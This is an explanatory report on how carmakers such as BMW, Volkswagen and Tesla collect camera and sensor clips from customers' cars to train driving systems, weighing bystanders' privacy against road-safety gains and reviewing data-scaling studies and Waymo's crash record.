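# Collecting sensor data from private cars to train self-driving systems: public benefit and individual privacy

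## Cars that record the road, and the people affected

Fleet data collection means gathering sensor data from many customer-owned cars in ordinary use. Carmakers and their suppliers use the data to develop driver assistance, such as automatic emergency braking, and automated driving, in which the car drives itself. Most of the data comes from public roads, so it includes people who do not own or ride in the car and have probably never heard of the programme.

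Suppose a driver is passing a primary school at ten past eight when a child runs out between two parked vans, and the driver brakes hard and stops in time. If the car is a new BMW whose driver has agreed to data collection, the braking may be a trigger event, a predefined situation that makes the car save and send a recording. BMW (2026) listed hard manual braking as one such situation when it announced its programme in March, alongside sudden swerves and interventions by the emergency brake assistant. The car keeps at most 120 seconds of video per event, according to BMW's *Data protection notice on the collection of video data*, and its software covers faces and number plates "as far as technically possible" before sending the clip. Engineers may then use the clip to train a later system to react sooner to half-hidden children. The car also sends the time and exact GPS position with the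 clip, which may show details such as the name of a plumbing firm on one of the vans. The clip also shows the child and some parents on the pavement, who were not asked for their consent.

### Who stands to gain or lose

Drivers get better assistance functions through BMW's software updates and give up some information about where and how their cars travel. In BMW's programme, they can refuse through a menu in the car or an app. During the pandemic lockdowns, Consumer Reports' *The Cameras in Your Car May Be Harvesting Data as You Drive* described an earlier mapping project in which refusing was harder. Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies driver-assistance chips and software to carmakers, ran the project. BMW drivers joined automatically when they activated their cars' connected services, and those who opted out could lose features such as warnings about slippery roads. Privacy experts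 told the magazine that insurers might one day use detailed road data to charge people more for driving on streets where others speed.

Passengers share the driver's protection in a crash. A record of the car's movements also shows where its passengers went, but the driver makes the decisions about that record.

A bystander is anyone outside the car whom its sensors record, including people in other vehicles. BMW points out that better emergency braking protects pedestrians and cyclists as well as the people in the car. But bystanders have no menu where they can accept or refuse recording. Twenty carmakers signed voluntary privacy principles in 2014 and promised to ask permission before using sensitive information about a car's occupants. The principles did not cover people outside the car, as Axios' *Watch out for self-driving cars* noted in 2019. Axios also asked half a dozen carmakers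 and technology companies how long they kept camera footage and who could see it. The few that replied offered nothing specific about bystanders.

The manufacturer gains a better product and possibly a second business. Consumer Reports cited a 2016 projection by the consultancy McKinsey that vehicle data could be worth $450 billion to $750 billion by 2030, counting all uses of the data, not only training. But the manufacturer must also pay to send and store video, and it faces legal risk, which Mobileye mentioned to investors as early as 2016. Views on whether the data is worth collecting have shifted. When Consumer Reports asked about raw camera data from private cars, BMW's head of driver assistance replied, "It makes no sense, and no one would pay for it." BMW began collecting short masked clips from such cars in Germany on 1 April 2026 and announced an expansion in Europe in September,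 according to MarkLines' *BMW to use customer vehicle data to enhance ADAS and road safety*.

Future road users are the people a better system would spare from a crash. Because nobody can name them in advance, people can easily overlook them or invoke them to support an argument. The child outside the school may be one of them. Most people belong to several of these groups in a single day, such as when they drive to work and later cross a street on foot.

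### What the sensors record

Cameras collect the most revealing data. Mobileye's most advanced assistance system on the market uses eleven cameras, seven long-range and four short-range, to see all around the car, according to the company's annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*). BMW acknowledges that its exterior cameras can capture pedestrians, cyclists, number plates, and the lettering on vehicles and buildings.

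Other sensors measure distance. Radar sends out radio waves and times their return, which works in fog and rain. Lidar does the same with laser pulses and produces a three-dimensional cloud of points, in which a pedestrian appears as a shape without readable features. Ultrasound measures distances of up to a few metres during parking. Some vehicles also have microphones, in the cabin for voice commands or outside to detect sirens, and these can pick up conversations.

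The car also records the time and its own speed, direction, steering angle and GPS position. BMW says it stores the exact position to avoid collecting the same junction repeatedly and to cover as many kinds of road as possible. That is sensible, but the position and time together also show that the child was at a particular school on a particular morning, even if software has altered the child's face.

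Some sensitive parts of a recording are also useful. Axios pointed out that engineers may need to see a pedestrian's face to know whether that person is paying attention to traffic.

Cars can also supply road data without sending images. In Mobileye's mapping project, software in the car extracts a description of the road and transmits only that. The project's head told Consumer Reports that no images left the camera, and that the company discarded the start and end of each drive to avoid learning where people live and work.

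### Assistance, automation and whose car it is

Mobileye classifies driving systems by what the driver must do. With basic functions such as lane keeping, the driver must watch the road and keep hands on the wheel. With more advanced systems, the driver can take hands off the wheel but must still watch the road. Both are driver assistance, because a human remains responsible for watching. Automated driving allows the driver to look away, at first only on certain roads. Its final stage is robotaxis, which have no driver. Under this classification, Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" is driver assistance, since its driver has to supervise it.

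The difference between driver assistance and automated driving affects how much data a developer wants. If an assistance system misreads an odd scene, an attentive driver can correct it. An automated system has to handle the scene without a driver's help, so its developers look for examples of rare situations, which the industry calls the long tail. Mobileye said in 2022 that its staff can search its archive for scenes such as "tractor covered in snow" and "traffic light in low sun".

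Developers can also look for such scenes with a company fleet, meaning test cars or robotaxis that they own and run. BMW argues that customers' cars capture rare situations that are "practically impossible to reproduce in test fleets or simulations". The company has an interest in making that claim, but millions of ordinary journeys would plausibly capture more rare situations than a few hundred test cars. The parking test cars that BMW operates with the supplier Valeo carry stickers that mark them as such, whereas a customer's car looks like any other, so a pedestrian cannot tell whether it is recording, or for whom.

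### When a recording is about someone

Personal data are information relating to an identified or identifiable person, so a photograph can contain them even if nobody in it is recognisable. In 2011 a man complained to Quebec's privacy authority that Google Street View, which shows photographs of streets online, displayed his house number and two police cars parked in front of his home. According to the Commission d'accès à l'information (2013), he worried that viewers would presume the police had been called to his address.

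Anonymisation means changing data so that nobody can reasonably identify a person in them. Consumer Reports says that Carmera, a mapping start-up, blurred the faces its cameras captured and realised that it was counting people as it did so. It could use the counts to calculate how crowded each city block was in a given month. Once the images are deleted, monthly totals for a busy block do not identify anyone.

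Pseudonymisation replaces direct identifiers, but people can still be identified with further information. A manufacturer might replace a car's identification number with a random code and keep a list matching codes to cars. BMW goes further and deletes the number soon after the clip arrives. It tells bystanders that it cannot identify them in its videos "without additional information about the location, time and type of situation", but offers to check individual cases if they supply it, so people in some clips may still be identifiable.

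The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on the use of personal data, has applied since 2018. It requires anyone who processes personal data to have a legal ground for doing so, and it gives people rights over their data, including the rights to see it, to demand its erasure and to object to its processing.

### How much there is

*Privacy of Groups in Dense Street Imagery* (Franchi, Sandhaus and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mobileye has about 200 petabytes (200 million gigabytes) of data comprising over 3 trillion images, compared with 220 billion images for Street View in 2022.

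Only the petabyte half of the Mobileye figure is supported. The company reported 200 petabytes in January 2022 and equated them with 16 million one-minute clips. Those clips total 960 million seconds, so 3 trillion images would mean more than 3,000 for every second of driving, whereas eleven cameras at thirty frames a second produce 330. The image count seems to come from Nexar, which sells connected dashcams and reported 3.2 trillion images (Nexar, 2021). *Lyft is also partnering with robotaxi companies* (Hawkins, 2024), apparently the article behind the claim, gives 5 trillion for Nexar and no image count for Mobileye.

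Nexar's *An AI Platform for the Real-World* repeats the figure of 5 trillion images, describing them as "processed", which does not necessarily mean stored. It also gives a figure of 200 million miles of road data a month. AutoTechInsight's *Nexar to merge with Nauto to enhance real-world driving intelligence* reports that Nexar has since agreed to merge with Nauto, a vehicle-safety company, and that together they would draw on more than 300 million miles a month in over 50 countries.

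Street View has grown too. Russell (2022) announced Google's figure of 220 billion images in May 2022, in *Street View turns 15 with a new camera and fresh features*. Google's *Turning 280 billion images into actionable infrastructure insights* reports that the total had passed 280 billion by March 2026. Nexar's total is about eighteen times larger, but that ratio overstates the difference in coverage, because a dashcam filming at thirty frames a second produces 1,800 nearly identical pictures of the same crossing during a one-minute wait at a red light.

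Mileage is also a misleading measure of how much data companies collect. Mobileye collected 34.5 billion miles of road data in 2025, from an estimated 8 million cars or more. That is about 95 million miles a day, compared with the 1.2 million Consumer Reports had found. But these are the stripped-down road descriptions, which then took up about 16 kilobytes a mile. At that rate, all the 2025 data would fit into little more than half a petabyte, a tiny fraction of the video archive. Tesla's customers have driven more than 10 billion miles with the supervised system switched on, and were adding about 29 million a day by late April, according to Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026), but Tesla uploads only a selection of what its cameras record.

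How often cameras return to the same place probably matters more for privacy than any of these totals. Franchi and colleagues stress that Street View offers occasional snapshots, while networked dashcams and driver-assistance cameras come close to continuous coverage. Pictures of a front door from every weekday might reveal a good deal about a household's routine, while a single picture reveals little.

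### The Street View precedent

Street View set off the first large dispute about cars that photograph streets, and Google responded by blurring faces and number plates. The Canadian case *Pia Grillo v. Google*, decided in 2014, showed that people can still be identified after blurring. A Street View car had photographed Maria Pia Grillo on the steps of her house in Montreal as she leaned forward to check her phone, with part of her breast exposed. The software blurred her face but not her car's number plate, as The Independent's *Woman successfully sues Google* reported, and her house was recognisable. Colleagues found the picture, and she suffered malicious comments at work. She sued for 45,000 Canadian dollars, and the judge awarded her 2,250 in damages for a loss of modesty and dignity, even though she had been visible from the street, according to The Irish Times' *Google fined for Street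 View images of woman's cleavage*.

The people who recognised Grillo already knew her. Blurring a face mainly prevents strangers and face-recognition programs from identifying someone, and is much less effective against a neighbour or colleague who can recognise the house and the car. Such disputes continue. Android Authority's *Google Street View captured this man naked at home* (2025) reported that an appeals court in 2025 ordered Google to pay about $12,500 to a man whom a Street View camera had photographed naked in his yard.

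Canada's Privacy Commissioner also found that Google's Street View cars had unintentionally collected personal information about Canadians and called this a serious violation of their privacy rights, according to Index on Censorship's *Canada*.

The precedent only partly fits fleet data collection. Google publishes its pictures, and the harm to Grillo came from publication. A training clip normally stays with the manufacturer and its partners, so the child outside the school is unlikely to be mocked by classmates over it. But Grillo could sue because she could see the picture, while the child's parents will probably never learn that the clip exists and would not know whom to ask about it.

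Fleet data collection ranges from 16 kilobytes of road description to two minutes of video at a school gate, so it is more useful to ask which kinds of collection are justified, and under what conditions, than to judge them all together.

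## How a recording gets from a customer's car to a training set

A modern car films the road while it is moving because its assistance functions need the images in real time. Very little of this video reaches the manufacturer. Software in the car and staff at the company choose the few minutes to keep, and the company's rules determine who may watch them. BMW's *Data protection notice on the collection of video data from customer fleet* describes most of these steps, which makes the company's programme a good worked example.

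### Sensing, overwriting and the trigger

The car's exterior cameras, radar and ultrasound sensors run together. Software picks out vehicles, pedestrians and lane markings, and functions such as emergency braking act on the result within a fraction of a second. Meanwhile, the car holds the latest footage in a buffer, which is memory with room for only a short stretch of video, and sends nothing to BMW at this stage. New frames overwrite the oldest ones, so footage is soon permanently lost unless a trigger event occurs.

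The buffer is necessary because the most useful part of an incident comes before the trigger. When a driver brakes for a child who has run out between two vans, engineers want to see the seconds when the child was still half hidden, before the driver touched the pedal. A BMW clip therefore covers the time before the event as well as after it, according to 潘 (2026), in *为改进辅助驾驶，宝马收集车主真实道路事故影像*, a Chinese article based on reporting by the American site Motor1. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels almost 1.7 kilometres in the two minutes of a full-length clip, so the footage can show a row of shops and dozens of people who had nothing to do with the braking.

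The car's software repeatedly checks incoming data against its trigger rules. In BMW's programme, a warning or a near miss is enough to start a recording, even if the emergency brake assistant does not intervene. BMW also lists obstacles on the road, such as lost cargo or wild animals, as triggers. The press release that launched the programme, BMW Group's *Start der Erhebung von Bilddaten aus BMW Kundenfahrzeugen für kontinuierliche Produktverbesserung* (2026), adds collisions that an assistance system prevented during a lane change on the motorway. The driver may never learn about some of these recordings, such as a clip of a plank on the hard shoulder.

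BMW presents all of these as examples and does not give a complete list. It also does not say how hard a driver must brake before the car counts it as a trigger event. With a low threshold, many ordinary stops at zebra crossings would count.

BMW tells bystanders that a car is very unlikely to save a recording of them during normal driving because trigger events are rare. That is probably right for one car on one street, but the total across all cars can still be large. If 100,000 cars took part and each saved one full-length clip a month, BMW would receive 1.2 million clips a year, or 40,000 hours of video. These numbers are illustrative, because BMW has not said how many clips it gets.

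### What the car saves, and with whose agreement

The car adds radar and ultrasound measurements, the brake pedal position, and the weather and light conditions to the video, GPS position and driving data. BMW does not list sound. The car records its GPS position for this purpose only during a trigger event, so BMW does not get a log of the whole journey. BMW wants the position to avoid duplicates and to help engineers find places where a function did not respond as intended, reconstruct the scene and look for regional patterns. The car encrypts the data package and stores it until it can send it.

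None of this happens unless someone has switched collection on. The notice is less clear about who that must be, because BMW refers in different passages to the consent of the "drivers", the "customer" and the "vehicle user". These are often the same person, but in a family that shares a car, one parent may have agreed and the other may be driving. BMW does not explain how the setting works in that case.

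The programme is also limited to new cars. In the spring it covered the iX3, i3, X5 and 7 Series cars that run BMW's latest operating system, and the company plans to add later models.

### Masking and upload

Masking means blurring, covering or replacing faces and number plates in images. When the programme began, the car did this before sending anything. In the main text of its notice, BMW promised masking only as far as technically possible, but in the question-and-answer section it said without qualification that the car obscures faces and plates before transmission. The qualified version is more believable, because face-detection software will miss some faces. Apart from those misses, no BMW employee could see a bystander's face, because the unmasked images never left the car.

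BMW expanded the programme in September 2026, and from the middle of the month cars could send it unaltered video, according to *BMW sammelt künftig Kameraaufnahmen aus Kundenfahrzeugen* (Nicolas, 2026), published on the German technology site ifun.de. 潘 reports that cars may skip masking faces and number plates only where local law allows it. BMW's systems now mask them before playback, when authorised employees open a recording for development work, though only "whenever technically possible", according to BMWBLOG, an independent news site about the brand.

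In April, BMW would have received the recording of the child outside the school with the face covered. Since September, the face may arrive uncovered. Developers may want uncovered faces to tell whether pedestrians are paying attention, and training software can use the original pixels even if no employee ever sees them. But masking used to keep most faces from reaching BMW, and now that the company can receive them, bystanders depend on its rules about who can open which recordings. It is unclear from the reports on the change whether BMW keeps the unmasked original after making a masked copy for playback, or which version its partners get.

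Some coverage still describes BMW's programme as it was in the spring, before the arrangement changed. Carscoops, a car news site, reports that BMW anonymises number plates before any data leaves the vehicle, where this is technically possible.

The upload is encrypted, and BMW also stores the data in encrypted form. Encryption prevents an outsider without the key from reading data intercepted during the transfer or copied from a disk. It does not restrict BMW, which must be able to decrypt the clips to use them. The car deletes its copy once the upload succeeds.

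### Removing the vehicle number

The clip arrives with the vehicle identification number, which BMW deletes "shortly after" the transfer, according to the notice, or "immediately" after it, according to the press release. Until the number is deleted, BMW could link the clip to a particular car and so to its owner. Afterwards, BMW says, nobody can trace the information to a specific vehicle.

The deletion protects drivers, because BMW cannot simply look up all of one customer's hard braking. A driver who withdraws consent can stop new recordings, but the deletion keeps BMW from knowing which old clips came from that car. To have one erased, the driver would presumably have to supply its place, time and type of situation, as BMW asks bystanders to do. Each clip also keeps its exact position and time, so one that starts in front of a detached house may still be traceable to the person who lives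 there.

### Selection, labelling and training

Once the clips are on the servers, developers first choose which ones to use. A thousand emergency stops at one badly designed junction are less useful for training than a few hundred at different junctions. BMW does not say what share of its clips it uses, or how soon it discards the rest.

A person or a program then labels the chosen clips with the correct answers that software learns from. In the school clip, this would mean drawing a box around the child in every frame and assigning it a category. BMW says its systems use only the general category "person" for people, because a car has to detect that somebody is there and which way they are moving, but does not need to identify them.

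Training uses the labelled frames to adjust a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. The network draws its own boxes on each frame. A second program measures how far these are from the labels and changes the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions over many clips, the network should also find children in streets that were not in the training set. BMW then updates customers' cars with the improved software.

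Developers normally keep some labelled clips out of training and use them to test each new version of the driving software. If a new version brakes too late in a scene that the old version handled well, they know something has gone wrong. Such tests are useful only if the clips stay the same from one version to the next, so a company has a good reason to keep them for years.

People are most likely to watch a recording during labelling and testing. BMW allows only a limited number of authorised people to access the data, monitors that access and keeps these servers separate from its other systems. It also hires outside development and technology companies to process data. It does not say how many people have access in total or whether the labelling happens inside the company.

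### Partners and deletion

A supplier that BMW pays to process clips may do only what BMW instructs. BMW also shares recordings with development and technology partners, including makers of car components, who use them for "their own development and research purposes" in assisted and automated driving. In individual cases it may pass data to other car manufacturers, after removing the vehicle identification and requiring the recipients by contract to use the data only in that field. If a partner works in a country outside the European Union that lacks a comparable level of data protection, BMW uses the EU's standard contract terms.

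The permitted purpose also includes "related vehicle technologies", a phrase that can be read quite broadly. The notice does not name the partners, so a bystander who wanted to know where a clip had gone would have to start with BMW.

BMW sets no fixed date for deleting recordings. It keeps video, sensor data and location for as long as it needs them to develop the driving functions, and regularly checks whether it still does. It may keep data needed for a vehicle's official approval until the end of that vehicle's life cycle, which can be fifteen years or more. The general rule limits storage less than it seems to, because a developer can nearly always say that a difficult scene might be useful for testing again. Deleting a clip also doesn't remove its effect on a network already trained on it.

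### Volkswagen Group

Volkswagen started before BMW. According to Volkswagen Group's first announcement, *Learning from Data*, the company planned to start in Germany in the fourth quarter of 2024 with Volkswagen and Audi cars. It was already using sensor data from customers' cars, and the programme added images. In January 2026 it began to extend the programme to around 40 European countries. Škoda's *Learning from data* (2026), the Irish version of the announcement, cites "successful experiences in Germany" as the basis for the extension. According to Eckardt's *Volkswagen Optimizes ADAS and AD With Data From Real Traffic Situations*, the Volkswagen brand went first, and Volkswagen Commercial Vehicles, Audi, Cupra, Škoda and Porsche are to follow.

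Volkswagen's triggers are close to BMW's. *Learning from data*, the Volkswagen Group's announcement of the European extension, lists the emergency braking assistant, manual full braking and sudden evasive manoeuvres. "Full" braking suggests a higher threshold than the "strong" braking in BMW's press release, but neither company publishes a number. The car can send camera images, direction, speed, steering angle and information about weather, visibility and light. It can also send the list of objects that its software detected from the sensor data at the time. This list is especially useful to engineers because they can compare it with the images to find errors, such as a cyclist the software missed.

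Volkswagen says it wants to learn from places such as a junction near an elementary school or a crowded supermarket car park. If a camera detects children playing near the kerb, the company explains, the car could build up brake pressure in advance and stop sooner in an emergency. Volkswagen also hopes customers will find the assistance functions good enough to leave switched on. This is a commercial aim, but it also makes sense for safety, because a function can't protect anyone if drivers find it annoying and turn it off.

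Customers must agree first and can withdraw their consent at any time. Each brand handles consent in its own way, for example through an option in the customer's online profile.

Volkswagen says much less than BMW about what happens to bystanders' images. In its announcement, it confirms that recordings may include pedestrians and cyclists, that individual information about them "is not relevant" and that it follows data protection law. It does not say that faces or plates are masked, either in the car or later, and it gives no maximum clip length or storage period. Its list of data does not mention the car's position. The group refers people to the individual brands' privacy pages for details. Unlike BMW's, the Volkswagen brand's notice to bystanders lists sound as well as images, so a clip could include part of a conversation on the pavement even if every face were masked.

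The group had been working towards such a system for some years. In 2021, Porsche's *The Big Loop* described a trial in which the company's engineering subsidiary used a "Big Data Loop" of driving data to improve adaptive cruise control, the function that keeps a set distance from the car ahead. In Porsche's example, an experienced driver in the fast lane sees a car on the right drifting slowly to the left and eases off the accelerator before the other car has indicated. An engineer would find it hard to write a rule for that kind of anticipation, but software can learn it from recordings of what happened next.

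### Tesla and shadow mode

Tesla has collected recordings from customers' cars for much longer than either German company. In 2017 it asked owners, in a message on the car's screen, to let it collect short clips from the external cameras so that its software could learn to recognise lane lines, street signs and traffic lights. Under the customer privacy notice in force in 2025, Tesla may use camera recordings for "fleet learning" only if the owner consents to data sharing, a setting owners can change on the touchscreen. The notice also covers the cabin camera, whereas BMW's programme uses only exterior cameras.

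Tesla promises in the notice that these recordings remain anonymous and that it does not link them to the owner or the car, except after a safety event such as a collision. "Anonymous" here refers to the customer, so Tesla is not promising to mask pedestrians' faces.

Tesla publishes a separate notice for its validation vehicles. These are a company fleet, so the notice does not cover a bystander recorded by a neighbour's Tesla.

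In public talks, the company's engineers have described shadow mode, one of their main methods for choosing recordings. A new version of the software runs on the car's computer and makes predictions from the live camera images, but it is not connected to the steering or brakes. The car compares these predictions with what the driver does, or with what happens on the road a few seconds later. A disagreement can act as a trigger event and start an upload.

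Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, explained at the company's Autonomy Day in April 2019 how it trained its software to predict when a car in the next lane was about to cut in, the same problem that Porsche described. The team requested recordings of cut-ins from the fleet. Because each clip ended with the lane change, software could go back a few seconds and mark the other car as one that was going to change lanes, so nobody had to label the clips by hand. Tesla trained a network on these clips and sent it to customers' cars in shadow mode. When the network predicted a cut-in that did not happen, or missed one that did, the car could send back the clip. The team added those clips to the training set and repeated the process until the network was good enough to influence the driving.

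In a talk at a computer vision conference in June 2021, Karpathy described a later project that taught the software to judge distance and speed from cameras alone. The team had written 221 triggers. Some detected events on the road, such as hard braking or driving into a tunnel. Others detected signs of trouble in the software, such as radar and camera giving different distances for the same car, or the detection of an object flickering on and off. After seven rounds of shadow mode, the training set held a million clips of about ten seconds from eight cameras. That is roughly 2,800 hours of driving, a small amount for a fleet of Tesla's size, which shows that a company can be very selective when it searches for its software's mistakes.

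When the driver and the software disagree, the driver may be the one who was wrong, perhaps because they were looking at a phone or following too closely, so developers still have to check which decision was better. Shadow mode also misses errors that the driver and the software share. If both fail to detect a cyclist, for example, there is no disagreement to trigger a clip.

Shadow mode makes it harder for bystanders to predict when they will be recorded. Most of BMW's and Volkswagen's published triggers involve a dangerous moment or a sudden manoeuvre, which people nearby might notice. In shadow mode, a man can walk calmly past a slow-moving car and end up in a clip because an unreleased program predicted that he would step into the road. Neither he nor the driver would have reason to suspect that the car had recorded him.

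At an event in August 2021, Tesla's engineers also described longer clips of 45 seconds to a minute, which they used to reconstruct a scene and label it automatically. The clips contained video and GPS data, and came from both Tesla's engineering cars and customers' cars. The company had more than a thousand people labelling data at the time.

### The three programmes compared

In the table, "not stated" means the company gives no answer in the announcements, notices and talks discussed above. Volkswagen's brands may give more detail in their own privacy notices.

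| | BMW | Volkswagen Group | Tesla (customers' cars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Emergency brake assistant, hard braking, swerving, prevented lane-change collisions, obstacles; full list not stated | Emergency braking assistant, full braking, sudden evasive manoeuvres; full list not stated | 221 triggers in one project in 2021, including disagreement in shadow mode; current list not stated |
| Clip length | At most 120 seconds | Not stated | About 10 seconds, or 45 to 60 seconds, in 2021; current maximum not stated |
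| Masking of faces and plates | In the car until September 2026; since then possibly only before staff watch a clip | Not stated | Not stated |
| Location | Exact GPS position, kept with the clip | Not stated | GPS data in the longer clips described in 2021; current practice not stated |
| Retention | As long as development requires; approval data up to the end of the vehicle's life cycle | Not stated | No fixed period stated |
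| Customer's choice | Opt-in | Opt-in, revocable at any time | Opt-in through the data-sharing setting |
| Bystander's choice before recording | None | None | None |

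## How fleet data improve driving systems, and how much they add

Most driving is repetitive. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) sorted more than 8,000 hours of recordings held by NVIDIA, a chip maker that also develops driving software. Keeping to a lane made up 91.8% of the data, turning 5.2% and changing lanes 3%. A random sample of such driving gives a network many examples of following a lane, but may include none of a child running out between two parked vans. Developers can't assume the network will handle a scene unlike anything in its training set.

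### How often a fleet meets a rare event

Suppose that a mattress falls off a lorry in front of a car once per million miles. One million customers' cars driving 30 miles a day cover 30 million miles, so they meet a falling mattress about 30 times a day. A company with 100 test cars, each driving 100 miles a day, covers 10,000 miles a day and meets one every 100 days on average, with a 37% chance of meeting none in the first 100 days. If engineers want 1,000 examples, so that some are at night or in heavy rain, the customers' cars will supply them in about a month, while the test cars would need more than 270 years.

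These invented numbers somewhat overstate how much the customers' cars would contribute. Only cars with suitable hardware and a consenting driver can take part, and a trigger has to detect the mattress. If the trigger detects it in one in ten encounters, the company gets three clips a day instead of 30.

A hundred test cars is also a small fleet compared with that of Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project. Waymo's mileage table adds up to about 221 million driverless miles by the end of March 2026, and the company reported more than 270 million by the end of June. The difference works out to over half a million miles a day. At that rate, its cars would encounter a falling mattress every two days and collect 1,000 examples in about five years. The million customers' cars would still collect them more than fifty times faster.

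### Training a system and proving it safe

A thousand clips of mattresses on the road may help a network learn to avoid them, but they don't show how often the finished system will crash. To estimate that, developers need many miles driven by the system itself.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, worked out how many for RAND, an American research organisation. Let F be the chance of a failure in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is then (1 − F) multiplied by itself n times. To claim with confidence C that the true failure rate is no higher than F, a developer needs enough failure-free miles to bring that chance down to 1 − C:

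n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F), which for very small F is almost exactly −ln(1 − C) / F.

The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving system's death rate is no higher, its cars would have to drive roughly 275 million miles without a death (−ln(0.05) ÷ 0.0000000109). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

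Even then, the developer would have shown only that the system is no deadlier than human drivers, and only if nobody had died in those miles. According to Kalra and Paddock, measuring a death rate close to the human one to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles. Showing that a system's death rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers takes about 11 billion miles, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so the same test for injuries takes 161 million miles, which a large robotaxi fleet can drive in a year. A larger improvement over human drivers would also take fewer miles to detect.

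The formula assumes that nothing is known about the car except its mileage. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, called this unrealistic because no company would put a car on the road without good grounds for thinking it safe. The contributor preferred to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence engineers already had. That seems a better question, but the contributor conceded that strong claims are still hard to prove this way, and the answer depends heavily on how good the earlier grounds were.

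Miles driven in customers' cars are weaker evidence that an automated system is safe than their number suggests. When the owner is driving, a human is avoiding the crashes, so those miles don't count as test miles for the system. Shadow mode provides slightly better evidence because it records what the software would have done. But it can't show what would have happened next, since other road users, such as cyclists, react to the car's actual movements. Miles driven with a supervised system switched on reflect the safety of the driver and the software together. And when the company changes the software, it has to reconsider how far the old miles still apply to the new version.

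Customers' clips are more useful for testing each new version on known scenes, though passing a thousand such tests doesn't give a crash rate.

### More data, smaller gains

To find out how much additional data helps, researchers train the same network on larger and larger datasets and measure its mistakes. A common measure is path error, the distance between the path the network predicts and the one the human driver took. This measure is convenient but rough, because the driver could often have taken another path just as safely.

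Naumann and colleagues trained a network to predict from camera images where a car would be three seconds later. They started with 16 hours of driving and repeatedly doubled the amount to 8,192 hours, from more than ten countries. The last doubling, from 4,096 to 8,192 hours, reduced the error by about 2.6%, from 0.936 to 0.912 metres. By extending the curve, they estimated that reducing the error by a further 1% would take about 4,000 more hours, 3% about 29,000 and 5% about 273,000. Their curves had mostly been too optimistic when tested on data they already had, so the real requirement may be higher.

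The illustrative fleet of 100,000 BMWs would collect 40,000 hours of video a year, so it would need almost seven years to reach 273,000 hours. But its clips would come from hard braking and near misses, while Naumann and colleagues based their estimate on ordinary driving, so the two kinds of footage may differ greatly in value per hour.

A larger network can also reduce the amount of data needed. When Naumann and colleagues enlarged theirs from 18.4 million to 31.5 million adjustable numbers, it matched the smaller network's best result with about 3,000 hours of data, 63% less than the smaller one had used. A company could therefore get some of the benefit of more data by spending more on computing, and record fewer people.

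*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from NVIDIA, shows the same flattening with far more data. The network's path error was 1.016 metres with 100,000 video clips and 0.880 metres with 500,000, an improvement of 13.4%. Quadrupling the number of clips to two million reduced the error by only another six millimetres, to 0.874 metres. The amount of training was the same throughout, and a network that trained for longer might have gained more from the largest set.

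Small reductions in path error may not make a car drive better. Naumann and colleagues let their networks steer in a simulator, on two stretches of motorway with little traffic, and measured how far the car got before it left the road. The distance rose with the amount of training data up to 256 hours, then levelled off at around a kilometre. They attribute this partly to a known weakness of learning by imitation. A network trained only on good driving hasn't learned how to recover when it drifts towards the edge of the lane, because the human drivers in its training set were rarely there. Another thousand hours of good driving won't fix that, but recordings of people recovering from mistakes might, and a fleet of ordinary drivers could supply many of them.

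Waymo's results are more encouraging. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, used 447,000 hours of driving, about 55 times as much as Naumann's group. They trained 84 networks of different sizes to predict how the Waymo car and the road users around it would move. Then they adapted some of these networks to steer a simulated car and counted failures, meaning collisions or finishing far ahead of or behind the human driver's position on the route. Failures kept falling as they used more computing power for training. But they increased network size and the amount of data together, so the result doesn't show how much more data alone would have helped.

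The researchers found that for every tenfold increase in computing power, it was best to make the network about 4.3 times larger and use about 2.8 times as many training examples. With the same amount of computing, the best driving network was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed correspondingly more examples. They suspect that this is because most driving is uninteresting, and they ask whether a network could learn more from fewer, harder scenes. They also saw signs that the error was approaching a minimum, possibly because their dataset was limited or because nobody can fully predict what other people will do.

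Several other groups have studied which data to add. In 2024, Zheng and colleagues trained on 30,000 hours of driving sorted into 23 kinds of situation. According to *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), adding rare situations helped more than adding situations at random. *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes a step-by-step method for choosing data. The developer sorts the available clips into groups, such as motorways, busy junctions and quiet streets, and uses short trial runs to measure how much the network gains from each. The developer then keeps adding clips from whichever group has the largest expected gain.

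Some of the flattening also comes from the software's design. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) compared two designs on five training sets, each about twice the size of the one before. A planner that outputs a single path improved less with each increase in data. A diffusion planner, which can represent several possible paths through a scene, did slightly worse with little data but was still improving at a steady rate on the largest set.

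A developer that already has thousands of hours of ordinary driving gains little from a few thousand more, unless it also improves its neural network. Well-chosen rare scenes add more. This favors collecting short clips after trigger events over recording everything, though a company that collects only these clips will miss dangers it hasn't thought of.

### What the crash records show

The strongest evidence that automated driving can make roads safer comes from Waymo's cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published an independent study of them in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver between 2021 and 2024 with 222 billion miles driven by humans in the same urban areas. Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo's cars had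 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. Their rate of crashes that injured someone was 81% lower.

Deciding which crashes to count was hard because robotaxi companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage to the federal regulator, whereas people leave about half of all crashes unreported. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for only 22%. This method is sensible but subjective, and a stricter or more lenient reader would get a different percentage.

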